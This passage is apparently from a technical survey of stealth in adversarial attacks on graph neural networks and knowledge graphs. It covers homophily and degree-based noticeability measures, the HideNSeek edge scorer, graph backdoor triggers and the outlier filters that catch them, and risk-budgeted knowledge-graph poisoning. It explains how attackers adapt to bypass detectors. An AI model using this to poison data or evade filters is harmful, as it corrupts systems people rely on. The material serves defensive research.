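X_u holds the features of node u, the sum runs over its neighbours j, and d is the degree. The cosine is 1 if the node's features point in the same direction as the weighted sum of its neighbours' features, 0 if the two have nothing in common, and negative if they point in opposite directions. Calculating h_u for every node gives a distribution H(G) for the whole graph G. An attack that turns G into Ĝ is homophily-unnoticeable if:

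> m(H(G), H(Ĝ)) ≤ Δ_H.

Chen and colleagues leave the choice of distance m open. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic would be one option.

They developed this definition for injection attacks, in which the attacker adds new nodes, such as fake accounts, and connects them to existing ones. A modification attack changes the edges and features of existing nodes. An injection attacker has much more freedom, because the new nodes can have any features within the range found in the data.

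Chen and colleagues use this freedom to convert a modification attack into an injection attack. Wherever the modification attack would add an edge between a target u and another node v, the injection attack adds a new node w and connects it to both. In a one-layer network without non-linear steps, the effect on u is the same if w's features are those of v multiplied by √(3/(d_v + 1)), where d_v counts v's original edges plus a link to itself. More layers need a different choice of features. The attacker then adjusts w's features in small steps to increase the damage. Chen and colleagues prove that, in their setting, these steps never increase the similarity between w and u. To push the prediction away from u's class, w has to become less like u, which lowers u's homophily. In their plots of homophily, injection attacks produced a separate cluster of unusually low values, while modification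 attacks changed the distribution only slightly.

### What the theorems establish

Theorem 1 states that, for any modification attack, some injection attack with an equal or smaller budget does at least as much damage. It assumes a fixed network without non-linear steps, a graph in which every node has at least one neighbour, budgets far smaller than the graph, and optimal choices by both attackers. The comparison favours injection, though, because one unit of the modification budget covers one edge, while in the conversion above one unit of the injection budget covers a new node, two edges and a full set of features.

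Theorem 2 introduces a defender who deletes every edge whose two nodes are no more similar than the least similar connected pair in the clean graph. Under this defence, the converted injection attack does no more damage than the modification attack it came from. The theorem assumes that the modification attack only adds edges, that the attacker plans against a linear network trained on at least one node of each class, and that each node's features encode its label exactly.

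The assumption about features is very strong. With C classes, it gives any two nodes from different classes a cosine similarity of exactly −1/(C − 1). If the clean graph has even one edge between classes, the defender will therefore delete all such edges, both the original ones and any that the modification attack added. In a real citation graph, where papers on different topics often share words and cite each other, the outcome depends on how well a similarity threshold separates original edges from those the attack added, which has to be tested experimentally.

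### Results against 38 defences

Chen and colleagues tested injection attacks with and without an added reward for homophily, against 38 defence models on six datasets. Some of the defences, which they call homophily defenders, remove or down-weight edges between dissimilar nodes. On Cora, the best of these classified 85.7% of the test papers correctly before an attack. Five ordinary injection attacks lowered its accuracy only to between 83% and 84%. With the reward for homophily, the same attacks lowered it to between 42% and 57%, below the 61.8% achieved by a model that ignored the edges.

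The reward made less difference elsewhere. The strongest defences, which combined robust models with other protective techniques, still reached 75% to 79% accuracy on Cora. Averaged over all the defences, the reward lowered accuracy on Cora by a further 1.6 to 6.3 percentage points, depending on the attack. Against undefended models, it made the attacks somewhat weaker.

These results are better evidence about filters than about the definition itself. Chen and colleagues found that enforcing the limit Δ_H strictly would remove all the injected edges, so they used the homophily defenders as a check instead and treated getting past them as approximately satisfying the limit. But a filter that removes dissimilar neighbours checks only whether homophily has fallen at particular edges, not whether the distribution as a whole has kept its shape.

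All of these experiments use evasion attacks. Chen and colleagues chose evasion over poisoning for several reasons. They argue that without a good definition of unnoticeability, a poisoning attacker can always exploit whatever the definition leaves out, and that a defender who has never seen the clean data cannot tell how badly the graph is corrupted or whether the labels still fit.

High training accuracy would not show the defender that the data is clean either. Chen and colleagues trained a graph neural network on Cora with random labels, and it still reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training nodes. They add that people are unlikely to train on heavily poisoned data in practice. In evasion attacks, by contrast, the defender can compare incoming data with a clean training graph.

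This is a good argument that stealth is harder to define for poisoning, but it doesn't make the problem less important. The argument applies best to someone who downloads a graph of unknown origin. A maintainer who keeps dated copies can use them as a reference even when the current version is poisoned, by comparing its homophily with theirs.

### Same degrees, different graph

Chen and colleagues also object to using degrees alone, because someone could shuffle the features among the nodes and change the meaning of the graph without changing any degree. For example, in a graph of six papers, papers a, b and c are about biology and each contains the words "cell" and "protein", while d, e and f are about physics and each contains "quark" and "lepton". Within each topic, every paper is connected to the other two, and one more edge joins c to d. Swapping the words of b and e changes no edges,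 so every degree stays the same, but each of the two papers now contains the words of one topic and is connected only to papers on the other.

| Papers | Degree, before and after | Homophily before | Homophily after |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and f | 2 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| b and e | 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| c and d | 3 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Average | 2.33 | 0.98 | 0.37 |

The degrees are identical, so Λ and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for degrees are both zero. Summary statistics of the words don't change either, since each word still occurs in three papers and always with the same other word. But every homophily value after the swap is lower than every value before it, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for homophily is 1, the highest possible.

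Nettack's rule for words would forbid this swap, because "quark" has never appeared with any of b's original words. But applying the rule requires knowing each paper's original words, and an observer who knows those could see the swap without the rule.

Preserving homophily doesn't guarantee that degrees are preserved, either. If all the papers in an isolated group contain the same words, each has a homophily of 1 however many edges connect them. An attacker could therefore connect every pair in the group, changing the papers' degrees but not their homophily.

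### Several statistics after poisoning

*Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning* (Sharma, Kukreja and colleagues, 2023) compares several graph statistics before and after a poisoning attack. The attack, NICKI, injects nodes so that a model trained on the altered graph misclassifies members of one class as members of another, such as fraudulent customers as legitimate ones. The table shows the results for Cora and for PolBlogs, a graph of links between political blogs, when the number of injected nodes was 15% of the size of the target class. The Gini coefficient is 0 if all nodes have the same degree and approaches 1 if a few nodes have nearly all the edges. Entropy also measures how evenly the graph's edges are distributed, and a triangle is three nodes that are all connected to each other.

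| Statistic | Cora: clean | Cora: poisoned | PolBlogs: clean | PolBlogs: poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-law exponent | 1.932 | 1.902 | 1.478 | 1.437 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.405 | 0.399 | 0.599 | 0.558 |
| Entropy | 0.360 | 0.367 | 0.842 | 0.873 |
| Triangles | 1,630 | 1,634 | 25,649 | 25,864 |

Sharma and colleagues take the similar exponents as a sign that the attack is unnoticeable, but they set no limit on how far an exponent may move, and whether the exponents count as similar depends on that limit. Nettack's test sets one. If Sharma and colleagues fitted the exponents to all the nodes by maximum likelihood, the corrected formula gives a Λ of about 1.4 for Cora and 4.4 for PolBlogs. The change in Cora would pass a conventional significance test but be about 350 times Nettack's threshold, and the change in PolBlogs would fail both tests. Even the smallest attack on Cora, with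 a fifth as many injected nodes, gives a Λ of about 0.06, which is still above Nettack's threshold.

The small changes may also have little to do with careful hiding. Sharma and colleagues used AFGSM, an older attack, for comparison, and it moved the exponent on Cora even less, to 1.911. They attribute the stable statistics to the small budget. A few dozen new nodes can hardly change the averages of a graph with 2,708 nodes, whatever the attacker does with them.

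NICKI also has an optional hiding stage, which makes the injected nodes imitate an existing class. It draws each fake node's degree from a power law fitted to that class, connects the node mostly to well-connected members, and generates its features with a model trained on real nodes. This stage made the attack much weaker. On Cora, with injected nodes equal in number to 10% of the target class, accuracy on that class fell from 82% to 43% without hiding, but only to 71% with it. Nettack lost little effectiveness by comparison, perhaps because keeping a few changes within a tolerance restricts an attack less than making whole nodes look ordinary.

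Sharma and colleagues also tried the homophily-preserving attacks of Chen and colleagues as poisoning attacks, by training a model on the altered graphs. On Citeseer, another citation graph, accuracy on the target class rose from 74% to between 75% and 83%. On Cora it hardly changed, and the attack lowered homophily despite the reward for preserving it. This was a hard test, because Sharma and colleagues cut the number of features the attacks could change, and the attacks had not been designed for a victim who retrains. Even so, the evasion results cannot be assumed to hold for poisoning.

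NICKI with hiding shifted the homophily of Citeseer upwards. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, a rise is as much of a change as a fall. An observer who compared the distributions could notice the rise, but a filter that only removes dissimilar neighbours would not detect it.

*Highly Imperceptible Black-Box Graph Injection Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) describes an evasion attack that chooses the features of each injected node one at a time. It limits the number of features per node because earlier attacks often created fake nodes with far more features than average. It also adds a penalty of (1 − h)², where h is the similarity between the target's features and those of its neighbourhood. This pulls the similarity towards 1 instead of towards its original value. In a citation graph, a paper that cited work from several fields could end up with suspiciously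 uniform neighbours, which a test for preserved homophily would count as a change.

Homophily can also remain stable when the attacker makes no effort to preserve it. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) attacked models that classify news as real or fake from the tree of users who retweeted it. In these evasion attacks, the attacker added real users from other trees but could not alter their features. With a budget of 10% of the edges, the attack reduced the accuracy of Graphormer from 98% to 38% on a celebrity news dataset. Graphormer is a graph transformer, a network in which each node can draw directly on every other node, not just its neighbours.

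Foth and colleagues calculated node-centric homophily for attacks with budgets of 5% and 25%, and found no significant shift towards lower values. For most models, the larger budget raised homophily on the celebrity news. They suggest that the users in these trees were already so similar that extra connections only averaged their features further. No altered graph had lower homophily than the training graphs, so a filter based on the lowest values seen in training would have removed none of them. They conclude that node-centric homophily does not capture the differences in features that the models use to separate real news from fake.

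## Testing a noticeability measure against an informed attacker

An attacker who knows which statistics a maintainer checks can look for edits that leave those statistics unchanged. Chen and colleagues did this by rewarding their attacks for homophily, or similarity between neighbours, which made filters that relied on similarity much less effective. Security engineers therefore usually assume that the attacker knows the defence, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) apply it to graphs in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, which describes a standard set of tests for attacks and defences. They expect a general defence to remain partly effective even when attackers know something about it.

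Noticeability measures also need to be tested against an informed attacker. An attacker who reports a low score is assuming that the defender relies on that measure, so, as Jo and colleagues argue, it should be one that a competent defender would choose. They look for a measure that responds to even a few false edges and whose score an attacker can lower only by doing less damage.

### Bypassable and overlooking measures

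A measure U is bypassable if an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of U, scores much lower on U than the ordinary version of the same attack and does about as much damage. U is overlooking if its score stays near zero for an adaptive attack that has changed a considerable share of the edges. Jo and colleagues call this share the attack rate and define it relative to the number of edges in the original graph.

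A measure can have either fault without the other. Suppose a score runs from 0 to 1, and an attacker who changes 1% of the edges can lower it from 0.9 to 0.3 without weakening the attack. The measure is bypassable, but it doesn't overlook the attack, since 0.3 is still well above zero. Another measure might stay near zero for every attack that changes less than 10% of the edges and rise steeply above that rate, whatever the attacker does. It overlooks small attacks, but an attacker who needs a large one can't bypass it. Both faults are matters of degree, because the definitions don't specify how far the score must fall or how low it must be.

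### Four existing measures on Cora

Jo and colleagues tested four measures on the citation graph Cora. Two are based on node degrees, one using the likelihood-ratio test from Nettack and the other the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. The remaining two apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to homophily and to the clustering coefficient, which is the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are connected to each other.

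The ordinary attack was PGD, which uses a model's gradients to search for harmful edges, run at attack rates from 4% to 20%. The adaptive version started with four times as many candidate edges as the budget allowed and kept the ones that changed the measure least. It lowered the scores by 64% to 100%, and by at least 97% for three of the four measures. It reduced the model's accuracy by at most 2 percentage points less than the ordinary attack did, and it did slightly more damage than the ordinary attack when adapted to the clustering coefficient or Nettack's test.

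The attacker could be selective because far more harmful edges were available than the budget allowed. At a rate of 4%, for example, the attack needed about 211 edges and had about 844 to choose from. Ruling out some of them barely weakens the attack if the rest do nearly as much harm. Lowering the limit δ might not help either, because the adaptive attack reduced some of the scores almost to zero.

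To test whether the measures overlook attacks, Jo and colleagues added edges one at a time, always choosing the one that raised the score least. The scores stayed near zero until the attack rate reached 5% to 12%, depending on the measure. None of the four scores became statistically significant (p = 0.05) before the rate passed 10%, or about 528 false edges. That is more than ten times the roughly 50 that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for degrees is bound to miss in a graph of this size.

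### A score for every edge

Jo and colleagues propose HideNSeek as a replacement. It scores each edge individually, then measures how well the scores distinguish the false edges from the original ones.

The scores come from a model called LEO, which estimates how likely each pair of nodes is to have been connected in the original graph. LEO combines three estimates, with weights that depend on the pair. The first comes from a graph neural network that runs on the altered graph. The second comes from a network that first builds its own graph by linking nodes that appear related, so it depends less on edges the attacker may have added. The third directly measures how close the two nodes are, using a measure such as the cosine similarity of their features.

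LEO has to learn from the altered graph, in which the false edges aren't labeled. It treats all the graph's edges as genuine and learns to distinguish them from an equal number of randomly chosen unconnected pairs. Because some of those edges are the attacker's, LEO leaves out the lowest-scoring edges in each round of training. This can work as long as the false edges are a minority that doesn't fit the pattern of the rest.

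HideNSeek turns the scores into a single number with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, lower a cutoff step by step from the highest edge score to the lowest. At each step, plot the share of original edges above the cutoff against the share of false edges above it. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen original edge has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one:

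> AUROC = P(score of an original edge > score of a false edge),

with ties counted as half. If three original edges score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs to compare, and the original edge wins five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 1 means that every false edge ranks below every original one. At 0.5, the ranking is no better than chance. (The formulas in the paper's appendix divide by the wrong totals. For an attack that only adds edges, they would put the false-positive rate at 1 throughout and make the area zero, so the published results must come from the standard calculation.)

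The AUROC is computed from separate shares of the original and false edges, so it doesn't shrink when false edges are rare. With one false edge added to Cora's 5,278 original ones, it is the share of original edges that score higher than the false one. The same edge would hardly change the degree distribution. In Jo and colleagues' experiments, HideNSeek gave a considerable score at an attack rate of 2% in most cases where the older measures were still close to zero.

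### Results by attack and dataset

Each cell in the table gives LEO's AUROC, followed by the highest AUROC among eleven other ways of scoring edges. LastFMAsia is a graph of friendships between users of a music service, and Chameleon and Squirrel are graphs of linked Wikipedia pages. The random attack adds edges at random. DICE connects nodes with different labels and deletes edges between nodes with the same label. Structack connects poorly connected nodes that are far apart in the graph, and Metattack accounts for the victim's retraining when picking edits. All the attacks had a rate of 10%.

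| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | LastFMAsia | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.894 / 0.824 | 0.926 / 0.893 | 0.914 / 0.826 | 0.931 / 0.922 | 0.973 / 0.970 | 0.976 / 0.953 |
| DICE | 0.899 / 0.834 | 0.942 / 0.896 | 0.932 / 0.847 | 0.941 / 0.932 | 0.960 / 0.944 | 0.938 / 0.947 |
| PGD | 0.874 / 0.809 | 0.931 / 0.882 | 0.930 / 0.881 | 0.853 / 0.896 | 0.880 / 0.943 | 0.926 / 0.955 |
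| Structack | 0.941 / 0.880 | 0.950 / 0.886 | 0.965 / 0.924 | 0.939 / 0.929 | 0.968 / 0.968 | – |
| Metattack | 0.894 / 0.840 | 0.893 / 0.886 | 0.856 / 0.791 | – | 0.963 / 0.958 | 0.970 / 0.972 |

LEO ranked first in 23 of the 28 cases, counting one tie, including every case on the three citation graphs. Structack couldn't make enough edits on Squirrel, and Metattack ran out of memory on LastFMAsia. Four of the five cases where LEO didn't rank first were on Chameleon and Squirrel, where most links join pages from different classes. Against PGD on Chameleon, six of the eleven alternatives did better than LEO.

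In three of those defeats, the winner was a simple model that evaluated an edge by the degrees, clustering coefficients or homophily of its two nodes. The older measures compare these same properties across the whole graph. The properties are therefore informative, but a test loses much of that information when it reduces them to one distribution per graph.

But no single property was reliable. Against PGD on LastFMAsia, the homophily model had an AUROC of 0.896 and the degree model only 0.252. A value that far below 0.5 means the false edges usually looked more genuine than the real ones when judged by degree, so a defender who relied on the degree model would have removed the wrong edges.

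Jo and colleagues built a similar learned scorer for node features and compared it with Nettack's rule for which words an attacker may add to a paper. On Cora, when an attack called RWCS altered 4% of the features, the rule had an AUROC of 0.522, barely better than guessing, and the learned scorer had an AUROC of 0.769. Against Metattack, the figures were 0.715 and 0.944. An attack that satisfies Nettack's rule may therefore still be noticeable to an observer with a better model of which words belong together.

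### How far HideNSeek can be bypassed

HideNSeek's score also falls when the attacker adapts, though by less. To compare measures, Jo and colleagues generated false edges with PGD, up to a rate of 10%, and added them to the graph in two orders, one random and one chosen to keep the score low. They then calculated how much lower the score was, on average, with the second order at the same level of damage. HideNSeek had the smallest reduction on every dataset, and the next-best measure's reduction was about 1.4 to 6.8 times as large.

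This is a fairly weak test because both versions end up with the same set of false edges, so the attacker can choose only which to add first. The earlier test on Cora let the attacker discard three candidates out of four, and HideNSeek held up better than the older measures in that test too. An attacker who searched from the start for edges that LEO rates highly might do better, but Jo and colleagues found it too slow to generate a new attack for every budget.

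They also measured the damage on a model trained on the clean graph, which makes the comparison an evasion test. The most harmful edges may be different once the victim retrains, so the experiment doesn't establish how much damage a poisoning attacker would have to give up to get a lower score.

The AUROC measures how conspicuous a typical false edge is, so it stays the same if an attacker doubles the number of equally conspicuous false edges, even though the observer then has more chances to catch one. That is a reason to keep the budget Δ alongside it. The AUROC is also undefined for an attack that only deletes edges, because there are no false edges to rank.

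A measure with a high AUROC can also produce many false alarms. Suppose a cutoff on Cora catches 80% of the false edges and wrongly flags 10% of the original ones, which is compatible with an AUROC of about 0.9. At an attack rate of 10%, 44% of the flagged edges are false. At a rate of 2%, the AUROC is the same, but the cutoff flags about 85 false edges and 528 original ones, so the maintainer has to check about seven flagged edges for each false one.

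### Defenders without the original data

Calculating HideNSeek's score requires the original graph to identify which edges are false. The older measures also need it, as a baseline. Zheng and colleagues consider this a basic flaw in the idea of unnoticeable poisoning. They argue that a defender who has the original data would train on it and ignore the altered version, while a defender who lacks it has nothing to compare the altered version with. In their view, it therefore makes no sense to require that the two be similar.

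They add that comparing statistics wouldn't help much anyway, because a defender who noticed a shift in the degree distribution still wouldn't know which nodes or edges to remove. So they recommend defining unnoticeability from the defender's point of view, and suggest that attackers adopt a finer constraint only once some defence gives them a reason to. Their own benchmark avoids the problem by testing only evasion, giving the defender trusted training data, and limiting the attacker with simple caps on the number of edits and the range of features.

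The argument is strongest against measures that assume the defender has a perfect copy of D. Defenders often have some trusted data, but not a perfect copy. For example, an online shop may have a trusted snapshot of last year's customer graph but need to train on this year's customers, who aren't in it. From the snapshot, the shop can roughly estimate how many links new customers usually have and whom they tend to resemble. But honest growth will hide a small attack from this comparison, and the snapshot doesn't help if it already contains the attacker's edits.

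The defender may also have checked a small part of the data by hand. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) proposes a defence against backdoors in graph neural networks for defenders with limited clean data. Such a sample may help the defender spot anomalies even if it is too small to train a good model.

Zheng and colleagues themselves give an example of how much a reference can reveal. In a 2020 competition on attacking an academic graph, the defenders could see the test nodes, without their labels, during training. The attackers injected new nodes later, so a defender could identify them just by remembering which nodes were there before.

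Some defenders need no reference because they know what such data normally looks like. A reader can reject (Paris, capital of, Norway) without having seen an earlier version of the knowledge graph. Similarly, an edge between two very different nodes is suspicious in a graph with strong homophily. GNNGuard, a defence that Zheng and colleagues mention with approval, gives such edges less weight. Comparing the nodes also shows the defender which edges to distrust, which a shifted degree distribution does not.

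LEO, the part of HideNSeek that scores edges, learns from the altered graph alone. HideNSeek needs the original graph only to compute the AUROC, which measures how well those scores separate the attack's edges from the original ones. A researcher who has created an attack always has the original graph and can compute this. A defender can use LEO without the AUROC by deleting the lowest-scoring edges before training. When Jo and colleagues did this at an attack rate of 10%, it raised the accuracy of three kinds of graph neural network, in one case to 12.4% above what the best rival filter achieved. The defender still has to decide how many edges to delete, because LEO would rank some edges lowest even in a clean graph.

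### Graph backdoors and the filters that caught them

In research on graph backdoors, defenders have kept changing the measure of noticeability. The attacker attaches a trigger, typically about three fake nodes, to some of the training nodes and labels those training nodes as a chosen class. A model trained on the graph learns to associate the trigger with that class, so the attacker can later attach a trigger to almost any new node to have it classified as that class.

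*Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found two weaknesses in earlier attacks. First, they had to poison many nodes. One such attack, GTA, generates a different trigger for each node. In OGB-arxiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers, it succeeded on 94.8% of targets when it poisoned 2,400 nodes, but on only 37.4% when it poisoned 80. Second, the triggers looked nothing like the nodes they were attached to. Deleting the 10% of edges that joined the least similar nodes cut GTA's success rate with 2,400 poisoned nodes from 94.8% to 1.4%, and lowered the model's accuracy on clean nodes by only about one percentage point.

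Their own attack, UGBA, picks representative nodes to poison, so that it needs fewer of them, and requires every edge in or attached to a trigger to satisfy

> sim(u, v) ≥ T,

where sim is the cosine similarity of the two nodes' features. The altered graph is enough to check this condition, so Zheng and colleagues' objection about the missing original doesn't apply to it. The right threshold depends on what is normal in the dataset. T had to exceed 0.2 on the citation graph Pubmed and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv, where connected papers have more similar features. With 160 poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv, UGBA succeeded on 96.6% of targets without a defence and on 93.1% after the same kind of pruning.

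The next critique came partly from the same researchers. In *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang and Dai (2024) point out that cosine similarity compares the direction of two feature vectors and ignores their size. The vectors (1, 2) and (100, 200) have a similarity of 1, although the second is a hundred times as long. UGBA's constraint did not limit the size of the trigger's features, and large features made the trigger easier for the model to learn. UGBA's triggers ended up far from all the ordinary nodes.

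An ordinary outlier filter could therefore remove them. Zhang and Dai used DOMINANT, an autoencoder, which is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs common patterns well and unusual ones badly. They trained it on the poisoned graph, with no clean copy, and discarded the 3% of nodes with the largest reconstruction errors. They also applied the filter to the triggers that the attacker attached at test time. The table gives the share of targets on which each attack succeeded. The pruning results are from Dai and colleagues, and the rest are from Zhang and Dai. Both papers used 10 poisoned nodes on Cora and 40 on Pubmed.

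| Attack | Cora: no defence | Cora: pruning | Cora: outlier filter | Pubmed: no defence | Pubmed: pruning | Pubmed: outlier filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 91.6% | 17.6% | 0% | 88.1% | 28.1% | 0% |
| UGBA | 95.1% | 98.9% | 0% | 92.5% | 92.9% | 0% |
| DPGBA | 96.7% | – | 93.9% | 92.6% | – | 91.8% |

DPGBA, Zhang and Dai's own attack, replaces the similarity constraint with an upper limit on each trigger's outlier score, and trains the trigger generator against a detector meant to distinguish triggers from typical nodes. These changes alone made the attack weaker than GTA and UGBA, because a model learns ordinary-looking triggers less easily. Zhang and Dai recovered the lost success by also training the generator to make the model represent the poisoned nodes similarly. So the outlier constraint did weaken the attack in the way Jo and colleagues ask for, but only until Zhang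 and Dai added this second training objective.

Later attacks added constraints. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) limits the range and type of the features an attacker may use, which would rule out the oversized features in UGBA. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025) again considers homophily, this time in attacks on models that learn from many graphs and then adapt to new ones. A fixed trigger that fits one kind of graph can differ too much from its neighbours in another, so the attack generates a trigger to suit each node.

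According to *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), the triggers from existing attacks are often similar enough to one another to reveal the attack, even when each resembles a clean node. Its defence, SimGuard, therefore looks for suspiciously tight clusters as well as outliers.

Each of these filters looks for a particular oddity in the trigger, which the next attacker can try to remove. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on the fact that a trigger can change a node's classification only by outweighing the node's genuine neighbours, which takes either many trigger nodes or a few very influential ones. The paper's defence, PRAETORIAN, gives each node one score for how easily an autoencoder can reconstruct its features from its surroundings, and another for how far its neighbours' predictions shift when its features are hidden.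 Like DOMINANT, PRAETORIAN needs only the poisoned graph.

DOMINANT discards nodes that are hard to reconstruct, while PRAETORIAN flags nodes that are unusually easy to reconstruct. An attacker who makes triggers more predictable to get past DOMINANT may make them easier for PRAETORIAN to detect. The two defences use different autoencoders, so some triggers may pass both, but the attacker has fewer to choose from than against either defence alone.

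Yang and colleagues report that PRAETORIAN reduced the average success rate of attacks, including GTA, UGBA and DPGBA, to 0.55% and lowered accuracy on clean nodes by 0.62%. The older defences did much worse in the same experiments, but Yang and colleagues ran two of them, the outlier filter and edge pruning, only during training. Both can also screen triggers at test time.

Yang and colleagues also tried attacks designed to evade PRAETORIAN. To succeed on at least 80% of targets, these attacks had to inject so many trigger nodes that accuracy on clean nodes fell by more than 10%, which a victim could notice by testing the model. When the attacks kept accuracy at its usual level, they succeeded on at most 18.1% of targets. The four older graph measures did not force this trade-off on attackers. But Yang and colleagues designed these adaptive attacks themselves, and one they did not consider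 might still succeed. UGBA also looked safe from detection until someone tried a filter that its designers had not considered.

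## Making each edit plausible

An observer can also judge records one at a time. For example, the maintainer of a knowledge graph may check whether each new fact is believable given the rest of the graph. Stealth then means keeping the edits' exposure risk, ρ, low, where ρ is a score that rises with the likelihood that the observer will catch an edit. Nettack's rule for which words an attacker may add to a paper is a crude version of this score with only two values, allowed and forbidden.

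A dataset can keep its overall statistics and still contain absurd records. Suppose an attacker swaps the tails of (Paris, capital of, France) and (Oslo, capital of, Norway). Every entity and relation still appears in as many facts as before, and each country still has exactly one capital. But most people who read either altered fact will reject it.

Edits that are each plausible can also be noticeable together. Suppose a graph lacks the birthplaces of 5,000 minor footballers, and the attacker enters Lyon for all of them. No single fact looks odd, since some footballers do come from Lyon, but a list of the most common birthplaces would reveal the attack.

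### Exposure risk in knowledge graphs

Banerjee, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on Knowledge Graphs*, replaced the usual cap on edits with a cap on risk. Their attacker picks a target fact f⋆ that is missing from the graph and tries to make it look less plausible by adding a set A of other facts. Write F for the original set of facts and s_F(f) for the plausibility score that a link-prediction model trained on F gives to a fact f. The attacker's problem is then:

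> maximise s_F(f⋆) − s_F∪A(f⋆) over the choice of A,
>
> subject to ρ(A) ≤ δ.

The second score comes from the same kind of model, retrained on the graph with the added facts. The limit δ is the risk budget.

To choose ρ, Banerjee and colleagues considered what a moderator could easily do. Many knowledge graphs grow with the help of a link-prediction model that proposes missing facts, so the moderator can use the same model to screen new contributions. They therefore set

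> ρ(f) = 1 − s_F(f).

A fact with a plausibility of 0.95 has a risk of 0.05. The risk of a set of facts can be defined as either the sum of the individual risks or the largest of them.

Their attacker can only add facts. They left out deletions because earlier work on ordinary graphs had found them very easy to detect. The obvious measure of risk for deleting a fact f would be its plausibility, ρ(f) = s_F(f), since a very plausible fact should look strange when it is missing. But an observer without a reference copy may still take the gap for ordinary incompleteness.

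### The count as a special case

If ρ(f) = 1 for every fact, the summed risk is the number of added facts, and the risk budget becomes the ordinary perturbation budget Δ. Counting edits is therefore equivalent to giving every edit the same risk. If instead ρ(f) = 1 − s_F(f), where the plausibility score s_F(f) is between 0 and 1, a budget of 10 allows 10 facts with a score of 0 or 200 facts with a score of 0.95.

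Even if ρ(f) were the probability of catching f, neither the sum nor the maximum would give the chance of catching at least one edit. Ten facts with a risk of 0.1 each have the same summed risk as one fact with a risk of 1, but the moderator is certain to catch the single fact and may miss all ten. The maximum doesn't change when the attacker adds a thousand more facts of equal risk, so it also needs a cap on the number of edits.

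But Banerjee and colleagues define the plausibility score s only as a real number and don't specify a scale, so it isn't necessarily a probability. In TransE, a fact's score is usually minus its distance d, so its risk is 1 + d. The summed risk of n facts is then n plus their total distance, or the number of edits plus a penalty for poor fit. In some other models, scores can exceed 1, so a very plausible fact would have a negative risk, and adding it would give the attacker more budget.

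Rescaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1 fixes both problems, but there are many ways to do it. Memariani and colleagues point out that a rescaling like the sigmoid function preserves the order of the scores. Preserving the order is enough to rank attacks by their largest risk but not by their summed risk, because two mildly risky facts may add up to more than one very risky fact on one scale and less on another.

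### Results under a risk budget

Banerjee and colleagues tested their attack, RATA, on FB15K and WN18 against three link-prediction models: TransE, the related TransR, and DistMult, which multiplies vectors where TransE adds them. They ranked the test facts by plausibility and drew 100 targets at random from the top 500, then drew a second set from the bottom 500.

The two rival attacks were DirectAdd, the direct attack by Zhang and colleagues, and CRIAGE, which works only on multiplicative models like DistMult. Neither accounts for risk, so Banerjee and colleagues ran both without a risk limit, added up the risk of the resulting edits, and limited RATA to a percentage of that total. The table shows Hits@10 for the highly plausible targets (a lower value means a stronger attack).

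| Graph and model | No attack | DirectAdd | RATA, 70% of the risk | RATA, 80% | RATA, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K, TransE | 51% | 44% | 46% | 43% | 42% |
| FB15K, TransR | 53% | 47% | 49% | 47% | 44% |
| FB15K, DistMult | 45% | 41% | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| WN18, TransE | 75% | 61% | 64% | 60% | 57% |
| WN18, TransR | 77% | 62% | 65% | 62% | 57% |
| WN18, DistMult | 78% | 64% | 68% | 64% | 59% |

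RATA matched or beat DirectAdd in every row with 80% of the risk, but was weaker in every row with 70%. CRIAGE lowered DistMult's Hits@10 to 38% on FB15K and 59% on WN18, and RATA equalled it only on WN18 with the full budget. For the implausible targets, RATA needed about 90% of the risk to match DirectAdd. Banerjee and colleagues explain that facts related to an implausible target tend to be implausible too, so adding them uses more of the budget.

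So the reduction in risk is about a fifth at best, and it's not clear what causes it. Banerjee and colleagues designed RATA to favour many low-risk facts over a few risky ones, with a cap of 50 additions, but they report neither how many facts it added nor how risky each one was. An attack that made a fifth fewer additions of the same kind would also reduce the summed risk by a fifth.

In another experiment, they discarded the riskiest facts from each rival attack until it fit the budget. As the budget shrank, both rivals lost effectiveness faster than RATA, whether the budget limited the total risk or the largest single risk. This supports considering risk during the search, though trimming a finished attack is a weak substitute for designing one within a budget.

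These are real poisoning experiments, since the victim's model trains on the altered graph. But they include no separate detector and measure stealth only by how low the risk score is.

### When the target is also the judge

In this definition, the moderator judges new facts with the same kind of model that the attacker is trying to mislead. Any blind spot in the model is therefore a supply of low-risk false facts. DistMult has an obvious one. It scores a fact by multiplying the vectors of the head, relation and tail entry by entry and adding up the products:

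> s(h, r, t) = ∑ hᵢ·rᵢ·tᵢ.

Swapping the head and the tail leaves this sum unchanged. If (Paris, capital of, France) has a plausibility of 0.95, so does (France, capital of, Paris), and an attacker could add this obviously false triple at a risk of only 0.05.

Training also exposes these models to few plausible false facts. A knowledge graph contains only facts presented as true, so the training program has to make false ones. *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo, 2024) explains that it usually does this by replacing the head or tail of a real fact with another entity. When the replacements are random, the model mostly learns to distinguish (Paris, capital of, France) from false facts like (Paris, capital of, photosynthesis), whereas an attacker can choose the false facts that the model is worst at recognising.

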